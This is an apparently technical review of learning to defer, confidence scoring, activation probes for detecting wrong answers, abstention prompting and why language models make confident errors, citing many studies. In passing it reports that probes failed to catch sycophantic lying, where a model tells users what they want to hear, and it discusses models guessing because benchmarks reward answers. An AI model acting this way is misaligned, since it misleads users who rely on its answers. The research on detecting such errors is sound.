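The capacities of the classifier and the deferral rule, d_H and d_R, are VC dimensions. A set of models has a VC dimension equal to the largest number of points that its models can label in every possible way. With a classifier capacity of 9, some combination of data and expert makes staged learning at least 10 percentage points worse. With a capacity of 99, that minimum falls to 1 point. The upper bound applies to the most favorable set of models with a given capacity, which may not be the set a developer uses, so it is less reassuring than it looks.

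In an experiment on CIFAR-10, the simulated expert was perfect on five categories and guessed on the other five. The advantage of joint learning again shrank as the researchers enlarged the classifier. A large model may be able to learn both groups in the example above instead of only one.

Staged learning also makes better use of scarce data. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 labeled X-rays, but the radiologist who will receive the deferred cases has read only 1,000 of them. Staged learning can train the classifier on all 100,000 and the deferral rule on the 1,000, while joint learning in its basic form can use only the 1,000. In another CIFAR-10 test, staged learning did better than joint learning when few images had an expert's answer, even when the joint method had first trained its classifier on the other images. Charusaie and colleagues also propose asking the expert about the examples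 that would reveal most about the expert's errors. In a small simulation, this reached a similar error rate with fewer expert answers.

On real data, joint training can greatly reduce errors in one group of cases but provide only a small overall benefit. *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020) compares the two approaches on CAMELYON16, a set of tissue images for detecting the spread of breast cancer. Joint training reduced the error rate from 29% to zero in the group of images that contained most of the human errors, but the loss over all images fell by only 2%.

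### What joint training promises

The advantage of joint learning in theory assumes that training finds the best possible pair of classifier and deferral rule, which is difficult. Training adjusts weights in small steps, but the number of errors doesn't change smoothly with the weights. Developers therefore minimize a smooth substitute, known as a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer. When deferral has no extra cost, the loss for an example is

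$$-\log p_y-\mathbf{1}\{\text{expert right}\}\,\log p_{\text{defer}}$$

The first term rewards probability on the correct label, and the second rewards probability on deferring whenever the expert is right. If the most likely label has a 70% chance of being correct and the expert has an 80% chance, the loss is lowest when the label gets 0.7/1.8 = 0.39 and "defer" gets 0.8/1.8 = 0.44. The system therefore correctly defers to the expert, who is more likely to be right.

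This surrogate is consistent, which means that minimizing it leads to the optimal rule if the data are unlimited and the model can represent any function. The guarantee doesn't cover a model that is too small. In the example with groups A and B, learning either group's labels lowers the loss by log 2, or about 0.69, per case in that group. The total reduction is larger for A because A has more cases. So even with joint training, minimizing the loss produces a classifier that learns A regardless of what the expert is good at, and the system keeps its 22.5% error rate.

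Realizable consistency is a different guarantee that does apply to limited models. If some classifier and deferral rule within the model's capacity together make no errors, minimizing the surrogate on unlimited data finds such a pair. In the example, the model would learn B and defer A. If no such pair exists, realizable consistency alone provides no guarantee.

In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) constructed a simple problem that a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule could together solve without error, yet all the earlier methods they tried failed to find a good pair. They then introduced a surrogate that is realizable-consistent for such models. They also proved that, even when a perfect linear pair exists, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair noticeably better than coin tossing unless NP = RP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Training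 can therefore fail to reach a surrogate's minimum even when that minimum is the right one. For problems of moderate size, they gave an exact method that searches for the pair with the fewest training errors.

### How joint training can harm the classifier

Joint training can also produce a classifier that is worse than an ordinary one, even on its own training data. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, traced this underfitting to the cost of deferral. With a cost c above zero, a common form of the surrogate becomes

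$$-\log p_y-c\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log p_j-\mathbf{1}\{\text{expert right}\}\,\log p_{\text{defer}}$$

The sum in the middle rewards probability on every label, including the wrong ones, much like the label smoothing in the previous section. Suppose there are 100 labels, c is 0.1, the expert is sure to be wrong and the correct label is certain. The probabilities that minimize the loss are only 0.10 for the correct label and 0.009 for each wrong one. With 1,000 labels, they are 0.011 and 0.001. The correct label still ranks first in theory, but a network learning from limited data can easily confuse labels with such similar targets. (Mozannar and Sontag's original version avoids the problem on examples the expert gets right, but not on the others.)

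Narasimhan and colleagues train the classifier without the penalty for deferring, c. One of their two methods trains a network to estimate the label probabilities and the expert's chance of error, then defers if the model's chance of error exceeds the expert's by more than c. If the model has a 30% chance of being wrong and the expert 5%, the system defers at c = 0.1 but not at c = 0.3. The developer can change c without further training. The other method freezes the classifier and trains only a deferral score.

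With specialist experts on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, both methods beat the joint losses at most deferral rates, especially when the systems deferred few images. When the penalty for deferring was high, the joint losses did much worse than an ordinary classifier that never deferred. With experts trained on every category, a plain confidence threshold was competitive with the new methods. These results favor separating the deferral penalty from classifier training, but they don't show that a standard pretrained model is always enough. The second method, for example, started from a classifier trained with a joint loss and the penalty set to zero.

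### Several experts

With several experts, the model can underfit even when deferral carries no penalty. The usual loss adds a reward for every expert who is right, which takes probability away from the correct label. With one expert who is right 80% of the time, a label that is certain to be correct gets a target probability of 1/1.8 = 0.56. With 20 such experts, the target falls to 1/17 = 0.06.

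*When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a loss called PiCCE that rewards only the highest-scoring correct expert on each example. When the label is certain, its target then stays at 0.5 or above. The table shows the error rates of the whole system. The ImageNet experts are simulated dog specialists, while the other two datasets have answers from human experts. The one-vs-all loss trains a separate yes-or-no output for each label and each expert.

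| Dataset and basic loss | Experts | Usual loss | PiCCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, cross-entropy | 4 → 20 | 42.7% → 48.0% | 42.1% → 41.3% |
| ImageNet, one-vs-all | 4 → 20 | 45.8% → 66.6% | 42.4% → 42.3% |
| MiceBone, cross-entropy | 2 → 8 | 15.2% → 16.7% | 15.2% → 13.4% |
| Chaoyang, cross-entropy | 2 → 8 | 1.3% → 3.4% | 1.2% → 2.0% |

An optimal system could never get worse with more experts, since it could ignore the new ones. With the usual loss, adding experts increased errors in all four rows. PiCCE prevented this in three of them, but not on Chaoyang. Liu, Cao and colleagues compared only jointly trained systems, so their results don't show whether an ordinary classifier with a separate deferral rule would have done better.

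*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in PiCCE. When two experts are both right, training raises the score of the higher-scoring expert and lowers the other's, so a specialist in rare cases may never be chosen. In a simulation of this problem, PiCCE never chose the specialist on the cases that both experts got right, while a new, decoupled loss chose the specialist 99.4% of the time.

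The decoupled loss trains the classifier's output in the ordinary way and trains a separate output for each expert to predict whether that expert will be right. The system then picks the classifier or expert with the highest predicted probability of being right. On CIFAR-10 with 32 simulated experts, many of them redundant, it reached 91.9% accuracy, compared with 90.8% for an ordinary classifier without experts and 85.9% for PiCCE.

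This success is weak evidence for teaching a classifier to complement its experts. Under the decoupled loss, the experts' answers do not directly affect the classifier's output, though they can still influence any layers the outputs share. If the outputs share no layers, the method is staged learning. In the example with groups A and B, the classifier would again learn A, with 22.5% errors. Another result suggests that the deferral decisions need checking too. On a dataset of forest types, the classifier was 94.1% accurate, but the system with deferral was 93.4% accurate. If both figures cover all the test cases, as they appear to, the system would have done better by never deferring.

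### Rules for a frozen model

Retraining a large model can be too expensive to consider. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, leave the model frozen and learn only the deferral rule. Their method assigns each question two weights, one that is higher the better the model does on it and one that is higher the better the expert does. The system defers when the ratio of the model's weight to the expert's is low. In the simplest version, with errors counted as 0 or 1, the ratio is proportional to

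$$e^{(p_M-p_E)/\gamma}$$

where γ controls how strongly the weights depend on accuracy. A threshold on this ratio is also a threshold on p_E − p_M, so it reproduces the optimal rule.

A more practical version replaces each weight with p + (1 − p)e^(−1/γ), which somewhat changes the order in which questions are deferred. At γ = 1, the ratio is 0.80 if the expert raises the chance of a right answer from 20% to 40%, and 0.87 if the expert raises it from 80% to 100%, so the system would defer the first question sooner even though both gains are 20 percentage points. In the experiments, the method was competitive with common alternatives and more robust when the researchers corrupted the data. It also lets a developer change the share of deferred questions without retraining.

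Additional requirements, such as fairness, can rule out a simple deferral rule without requiring retraining. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, point out that a fair model and a fair expert can form an unfair system. For example, both might approve half the applicants in each of two groups. If the system defers mostly applicants the expert would approve from one group, and mostly applicants the expert would refuse from the other, the groups' approval rates will differ. Their solution estimates the relevant probabilities once, then uses them to choose both the answers and the deferrals. This changes some of the classifier's decisions but not the model that estimates the probabilities.

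The expert's time is another constraint. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a fixed language model that can pass questions to a limited number of human experts. Each deferral carries a penalty that rises as the experts get busier. If an expert would improve the chance of a right answer by 20 points, deferring is worthwhile when the penalty is 0.05 but not when a queue has raised it to 0.30. The system also learns only from the questions it defers, and the experts' answers arrive late. If it stops deferring one kind of question, it gets no new evidence about whether that was a mistake.

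### Deferral between language models

With two language models, a confidence threshold could work well if the small model is unsure mainly where the large one would be right. Jitkrittum and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Narayan and colleagues in which this held for certain pairs of pretrained models. Their own three failure cases come from image classification, but similar problems seem likely with text. A model specialized in programming may be a poor expert on law, and an ambiguous question may be no easier for a larger model.

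In the earlier Gemma 3 results, the larger model's accuracy on MMLU was 14.9 percentage points higher than the smaller model's. A perfect deferral rule could match the larger model's accuracy by deferring only 14.9% of the questions, while deferring the same number at random would raise accuracy by only about 2 points. If the smaller model also gets some questions right that the larger one misses, a perfect rule could do better than either model alone.

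Deferral to a stronger model can also fall far short of what a developer needs. In the earlier NewsQA test, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash could answer only 5.0% and 20.9% of the questions within the error limit. If Llama passed everything else to DeepSeek and each kept its own threshold, the pair could answer at most 25.9%, even with no overlap between the questions each could handle, which is far below the required 60%. At least 74% of the questions would have to go to a person or a better model, or stay unanswered.

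## How well can wrong answers be detected without changing the language model?

Filters and deferral rules both need a confidence score. Probes of an unchanged language model's internal activations often detect errors better than other methods on questions like those the probes were trained on, but they can lose that advantage on new kinds of questions.

### How to compute the scores

| Score | What it requires | Extra cost per question |
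|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | token probabilities | none |
| P(True) | token probabilities | one short call |
| Stated confidence | text only | a few words or one short call |
| Agreement between samples | text only | several more answers |
| Semantic entropy | text only, in its simplest form | several more answers, plus grouping them by meaning |
| Probe | internal activations and labeled answers | almost none |
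| Separate verifier | text only | a run of a second model |

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each one a probability given the text before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36. Long answers get low products, so many methods use the geometric mean instead (0.71 here) or the lowest single value (0.5). These scores depend on wording as well as content, because a model can give a fact a high total probability but split it between several phrasings. They are also not always available, since OpenAI doesn't release token probabilities for its reasoning models, as Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) note in *Knowing When to Abstain*.

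To compute P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, the developer shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true or false. The score is the probability the model assigns to the token "True". For stated confidence, the developer asks the model to give its confidence as a number.

Agreement is the share of sampled answers that match the main one. Semantic entropy, from Kuhn and colleagues in 2023, also takes into account how the other samples are spread. A second model groups the samples by meaning, usually putting two answers together if each implies the other. If p_c is the share of samples in group c, then

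$$\text{SE}=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

Suppose a developer samples ten answers to a question about someone's birthplace. Six name Vienna in various wordings, three name Graz and one names Linz. Semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90. If the four other answers each name a different city, agreement is still 0.6 but semantic entropy rises to 1.23. If all ten name Vienna, semantic entropy is zero, even if Vienna is wrong. Without grouping the answers by meaning, ten different wordings would give an entropy of 2.30 in every case.

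Sampling multiple answers takes a lot of computation. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for models that handle both images and text, semantic entropy takes 6 times as much computation as stated confidence with five samples and 11 times as much with ten. Kossen and colleagues avoided the repeated sampling by training a probe to predict semantic entropy from a single answer. But such a probe still estimates how uncertain the model is rather than whether its answer is right.

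Most probes predict correctness directly. As the model writes, it computes a long list of numbers, h, at each layer and token. A linear probe gives each number a weight and turns the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{right})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

The developer fits w and b to answers marked right or wrong. The probe's performance depends heavily on which token it reads. Earlier probes usually read the end of the whole response, but in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that the signal was strongest at the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". On trivia questions, moving the probe to the exact answer raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

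A verifier is a second model that reads the question and answer and judges whether the answer is right. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), an open "observer" model also reads another model's answer, but a probe then uses the observer's activations to judge it. This makes probes possible for closed models, whose activations developers can't see.

### How well the scores work

The table gives AUROC for different scores on the same model and questions. The Mistral and Llama-3-8B results come from Orgad and colleagues, the Gemma results from *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), and the Llama-3.3-70B results from *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026).

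| Model and questions | Stated confidence | P(True) | Token probabilities | Agreement | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, trivia | – | 0.74 | 0.75 | – | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, math | – | 0.60 | 0.71 | – | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trivia | – | 0.73 | 0.79 | – | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, math | – | 0.59 | 0.89 | – | 0.95 |
| Gemma 3 4B, short questions | 0.55 | – | 0.70 | – | 0.81 |
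| Llama-3.3-70B, questions about tables | 0.52 | 0.57 | – | 0.75 | – |

The probes did best wherever the researchers tested them, but the probes were trained on labeled answers to similar questions, while the other scores needed no training. Their lead was sometimes small, as on trivia with Llama. Stated confidence was close to guessing for both models that had a result. On the table questions, semantic entropy did about as well as plain agreement (both used five samples), so grouping by meaning added little there. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), semantic entropy did worse than answer probability on all four tasks with the older Llama-2-13B.

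The Gemma paper also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for agreement among ten samples. However, its score appears to count how many samples are correct, which requires the answer key. Without the key, a developer can count only how many samples match each other.

Stated confidence can work much better in newer, larger models. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested models as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. On one set of tasks, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A separate judge did slightly better for Claude (0.96) but much worse for Gemini (0.68). On two other sets of tasks, the judge's AUROC for Claude was only 0.64 and 0.81, so a judge that works for one kind of task may not work for another.

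In the same paper, Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded 80.5% of the time on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps. Withholding the least confident 10% of results raised the success rate among the rest to 89.2%. The a/c limit is 89.4%, so nearly all the withheld results were failures.

Probes seem most useful for detecting common misconceptions, which a model may repeat with confidence. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that probes far outperformed P(True) and semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite such errors. On standard questions, the methods scored about the same. But the study tested the probes on right and wrong answers supplied by the dataset, not answers the models had written, so the probes may do worse in actual use.

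The best score can also depend on how performance is measured. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three scores for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 hard science questions. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, but stated confidence had the better AURC, 0.30 against 0.44. With so few questions, all these differences could be due to chance.

### Do probes work on new kinds of questions?

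Orgad and colleagues trained probes to detect wrong answers on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most probes did better than guessing, but they rarely did better than token probabilities, which require no training. When a probe did, the training and test datasets usually called for similar skills, such as recalling facts.

Even these results are somewhat inflated, because the researchers counted a reversed score as a success. They recorded a probe with an AUROC of 0.30, which usually ranks wrong answers above right ones, as 0.70. A developer would need labeled answers from the new dataset to know that such a probe should be reversed.

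Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) found much the same with seven datasets in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. Probes transferred between three sets of factual questions but not to biology or math. The researchers then compared the directions of the probes' weights. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Pairs with more similar directions transferred better, although similarity explained only about a third of the variation in transfer.

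A probe trained on every task except the target did much worse than one trained on the target itself. Adding the target task to the training mix brought performance close to that of the specialized probe. Cho and colleagues are more optimistic. Their probes had an AUROC of only 0.39 to 0.66 when trained on one dataset and tested on another, but 0.73 to 0.91 after training on several datasets together. That joint training may have included the kinds of questions in the test, which would make the two papers' results consistent.

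Later tests also show that the kind of change matters:

- In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes for Llama-3.3-70B transferred well between five types of truth, but failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model says what the user wants to hear. Training on all the domains together worked well for all of them.
- *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that medical probes mostly survived a change between formal and informal language, but not negation or a move to a different dataset.
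- In *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), an ensemble of probes trained on biographies scored 77.2 out of 100 on similar questions, compared with 75.6 for the entropy of the model's token predictions. On other topics, the scores were 66.4 and 66.2, so the probes' small advantage had almost vanished.

Probes can transfer well to a different kind of question. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU exam questions than probes trained on MMLU itself, possibly because simple statements provide cleaner training data. But a developer can't assume a probe will transfer well without testing it.

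Retraining a probe takes few labeled examples. With GPT-2, a small, old model, Cho and colleagues reached 90% of the full-data AUROC using 25 examples. Instead of training a classifier, they averaged the activations for right answers and for wrong ones, then checked which average a new answer's activations were closer to. Setting a reliable threshold takes more labels, and an old threshold may fail even when the probe still ranks answers well, according to *Grounding Probes*.

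### Prompting the model to abstain

A developer can also prompt the model to decide when to abstain. This needs no separate score, but it gives the developer less control over coverage.

Machcha and colleagues added an explicit option to abstain to about 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions. In some versions of the questions, they also removed the fact most important for finding the answer. They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible answers that should include the right one 90% of the time. A larger set means more uncertainty. For most models, adding the option to abstain enlarged the sets more than removing the key fact did.

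Adding an "abstain" option can enlarge the sets even if the model ranks the medical answers exactly as before, because the option can itself enter the set and takes probability away from the others. Larger sets therefore don't prove that the option made the models better at recognizing doubt.

A smaller test checked whether the models abstained on the right questions. Human annotators judged that a clinician should abstain on 38 of 49 questions with missing information. The Qwen models abstained on only five of those 38, or 13%, and on two of the other 11. With so few cases, the true rate could range from about 5% to nearly 30%, but even at the high end the models would answer most of the questions on which they should abstain.

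Prompt wording can have extreme effects on how often a model answers. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models to reply "I don't know" when uncertain about questions from PopQA, which covers many obscure facts. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions and GPT-5 mini answered 29%, but Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2%.

With the paper's own prompt, the model must state its confidence and is told that it will score +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. Under this scoring, a model should answer only if it is more than 70% sure. The prompt also includes norms such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence". The table compares this prompt with a threshold on stated confidence when both methods answer the same share of questions.

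| Model | Coverage | Wrong answers, I-CALM prompt | Wrong answers, confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7% | 51.5% | 57.1% |

The threshold did better on GPT-5 mini, the prompt did better on Llama, and the difference on Gemini was within the margin of error. The paper's main result is an average improvement of 28.7% in abstention quality, which it measures as the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. Abstention quality rose 78% on Llama and 16% on Gemini but fell 8% on GPT-5 mini. The norms did help within the prompt, though. Removing them raised GPT-5 mini's error rate from 36% to 42%, partly because the model then answered more questions.

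*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested models on 4,326 short factual questions, first alone and then with the right answer and three plausible wrong ones as options. With the options, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 73%, and its ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.04. Calibration improved mostly because accuracy rose to match the model's already high confidence. Since the right answer was always among the options, random guessing would have scored 25%, so the test doesn't show that wrong alternatives by themselves make a model more careful. The prompt also has limited practical use, because a developer who could always list the right answer would have little need for the model.

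The options also caused some new errors. GPT-4o got 137 questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the options, about 9% of its original right answers. Smaller models lost a larger share of their original right answers, about 30% for GPT-4o mini. Chhikara concludes that larger models are more prone to distraction, but bases this on a different measure, the share of changed answers that got worse.

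### Do models act on their own confidence?

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that they would gain 1 point for a right answer, get 0 for abstaining and lose points for a wrong answer, with a penalty between 0.1 and 100. By Chow's rule, a model should answer only if it is more than 91% confident when the penalty is 10, and more than 99% confident when it is 100. But the models answered almost every question whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence barely changed. Telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

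The mismatch was clearest on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. At penalties of 10 and above, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51%, but its decisions were consistent with its stated confidence only 19% of the time.

The researchers then applied Chow's threshold externally to the models' stated confidence, which improved all ten models' scores. GPT-5-nano's average, after dividing by one plus the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost zero. But all ten averages were still negative, so withholding every answer would have scored better. The threshold made the decisions consistent with the models' confidence, but it couldn't correct confidence that was too high. On the easier GPQA Diamond science questions, the threshold gave nine of the ten models a positive score averaged over all penalties.

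Zong and colleagues similarly found that raising the announced penalty from 1 to 100 points left GPT-5 mini's error rate at about 42%. Rewarding abstention had more effect, but the model still didn't follow the payoffs consistently. When abstaining earned 40 points and answering earned at most 1, it should never have answered, but the published rates imply that it answered about 43% of the questions.

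There is also evidence that a model's internal confidence affects its choices. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions, then repeated them with a fifth option to abstain. The probability GPT-4o assigned to its original answer predicted whether it would later abstain, and this effect was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or topic. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

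The researchers also found a direction in the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B that distinguished high-confidence from low-confidence cases, and pushed the activations both ways along it. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. The direction therefore influences the decision to abstain, but the experiment is partly circular. In this experiment, the researchers defined confidence as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining, so a push toward high confidence should reduce abstention. The GPT-4o result doesn't have this problem because the confidence came from a test without an option to abstain.

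GPT-4o made poor use of its confidence when deciding whether to abstain. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions, but this only raised the accuracy of its given answers from 63.7% to 69.1%. On similar questions, its answer probability distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, an external threshold on that probability would have reached about 94% accuracy while answering the same share of questions. The prompt may partly explain the gap, since it included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one.

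These findings may be compatible with those of Wang and colleagues. A model given a penalty has to work out the threshold itself. But Kumaran and colleagues also tested prompts that stated the threshold, and the models' abstention followed it. Even so, the prompt that worked for the other models had little effect on Gemma, and the researchers had to try 20 rewordings to find a good one. An external threshold avoids this dependence on wording.

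### Replacing wrong answers

Voting, retrieval and tools can correct a wrong answer without retraining, whereas a filter can only withhold it. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and one of these methods corrects 80 errors but spoils 20 right answers. Accuracy rises from 80% to 86%. The best possible accuracy at 90% coverage rises from 88.9% to 95.6%, although reaching it still requires a good confidence score.

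In voting, the system samples several answers and gives the most common one. If there are two possible answers and each sample has a 60% chance of being right, a vote among five is right 68% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the vote is right 32% of the time. Voting therefore raises accuracy on questions the model usually gets right and lowers it on those it usually gets wrong.

A probe can sometimes find a right answer that a majority vote would miss. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question and chose the one their probe rated most likely to be right. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, this improved accuracy on trivia, math and a test of pronoun understanding. The gains reached 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions where the model didn't favor the right answer. The method can't help if none of the samples is right, and the researchers present it as a way to study what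 the model encodes, not as a finished product.

Retrieval searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. This can supply a fact the model lacks, much as adding the missing definition to the prompt helped Jev in the earlier test.

But extra text can also create confident errors if an irrelevant passage misleads the model, as the lines about a school project did in the hydrochloric acid example. Finding the right documents isn't enough to prevent these errors, since GPT-5.6 Sol made them even with only the relevant financial documents in its folder.

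A system can check whether the retrieved passages support the answer. The probe in *Grounding Probes* does this with an AUROC of 0.894 on its main dataset and 0.837 to 0.943 on questions from another one. Comparing only answers of similar length lowered the main result to 0.881, so the probe's success does not come only from spotting long answers. However, if a retrieved passage is wrong, an answer that repeats it will pass the check.

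Tools can test some answers more directly. A calculator can correct a multiplication error, and a system can run a program the model has written and ask for another attempt if the program fails. These checks catch only the kinds of error the tool tests for. If a model misreads a question and calculates the wrong quantity, checking the arithmetic with a calculator will not reveal the mistake.

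## Which confident errors get past inference-time filters?

A filter can catch a wrong answer only if the answer's confidence score is lower than the scores of most right answers. Wrong answers often score too high to be caught when the model repeats them almost every time it is asked, or when it can answer the same question correctly in another wording. The training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot also seems to make confident errors more common.

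### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who guess on exams. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. In Chow's terms, the penalty for an error is zero (L = 0), so the threshold is zero too. Of ten popular tests, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they end up favoring models that guess.

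*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5 mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. o4-mini was more accurate over the full set, but 79% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 57% for GPT-5 mini. When the prompt told GPT-5 mini to make its best guess, it answered nearly everything and its accuracy rose to 21.8%. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so most of its earlier abstentions had prevented an error.

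The incentive explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but it doesn't directly explain why a wrong answer gets a probability of 0.95. Rewarding accuracy can cause that too. Suppose a question has three plausible answers, with chances of 40%, 30% and 30% of being right. A model that gives each answer as often as it is likely to be right scores 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 34%, while a model that always gives the first answer scores 40%. Training for accuracy therefore pushes the probability of the first answer toward 1, even though that answer is wrong 60% of the time. Token probabilities and agreement between samples then both overstate the chance that the answer is right.

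Real models show signs of this. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards.

### What the lower bound on errors implies

The same researchers also prove that some errors are unavoidable for a well-calibrated base model, meaning one trained only to predict text. Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which didn't cover prompts or abstentions. In simplified notation, the newer bound is

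$$\text{error rate} \ge 2e - \frac{V}{E} - \delta$$

Here e is the error rate when someone uses the model's probabilities to sort valid responses from wrong ones, in a test with equal numbers of each. V and E are the numbers of valid and wrong responses to a question. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's responses depart from the training text, by comparing how often each contains responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/E.

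Suppose the training text always gives a date when someone asks for a birthday, and the model has learned 80% of the birthdays but has no information on the other 20%. Each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the model spreads its guesses evenly over all dates for the birthdays it hasn't learned, it matches the training text, so δ is zero. It can't recognize the right dates for those birthdays, which make up 10% of the sorting test, so e is 0.1. The bound is 20% − 0.5% = 19.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 19.9%.

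If the model instead outputs "I don't know" for the missing birthdays, it makes no errors. The sorting error is still 0.1, but δ rises to 0.2 because the model abstains where the training text would give a date. The bound falls below zero, so it doesn't rule out any error rate. A model must either make errors or depart from its training text, and abstaining is one way to depart. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that uses a question-answer database and a calculator, and answers "I don't know" to everything else.

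Calibration in this theorem also differs from calibration of a confidence score. In the example, the abstaining model departs from the training text, but its confidence in the answers it gives can still be perfectly calibrated.

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the researchers link the bound to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If that share is 20%, a base model should get at least about 20% of such facts wrong. But these errors needn't be confident. In the example above, each guessed date has a probability of only 0.3%, so almost any confidence threshold would filter it out.

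### Errors that repeat in every sample

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple filter on four leading models. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the system abstained. The published scores imply approximately these results:

| Model | Coverage | Wrong among given answers | Errors that got past the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% → 70% | 28% → 13% | 32% |
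| GPT-5 | 93% → 56% | 47% → 25% | 32% |
| Grok 4 | 96% → 51% | 49% → 29% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% → 54% | 45% → 37% | 67% |

The filter removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models but only a third for Claude, which had declined a third of the questions without the filter. The filter also removed between 8% and 27% of each model's right answers. Accuracy therefore fell for all four models, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the filter.

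More samples would catch some of the remaining errors, but not all. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all mean the same as the model's wrong main answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion weights, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

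They then tested how well different scores separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows the AUROC range across four models and two datasets, one of trivia questions and one of science questions.

| Score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
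| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Same-dataset probe plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy fails almost by definition here, because the researchers selected errors on which all samples agree, while some right answers vary between samples and so look less certain than the errors. The drop for the other scores is more informative, because the researchers didn't use those scores to select the errors. Even the probes became less accurate, so these errors also look more like right answers in the model's internal activations.

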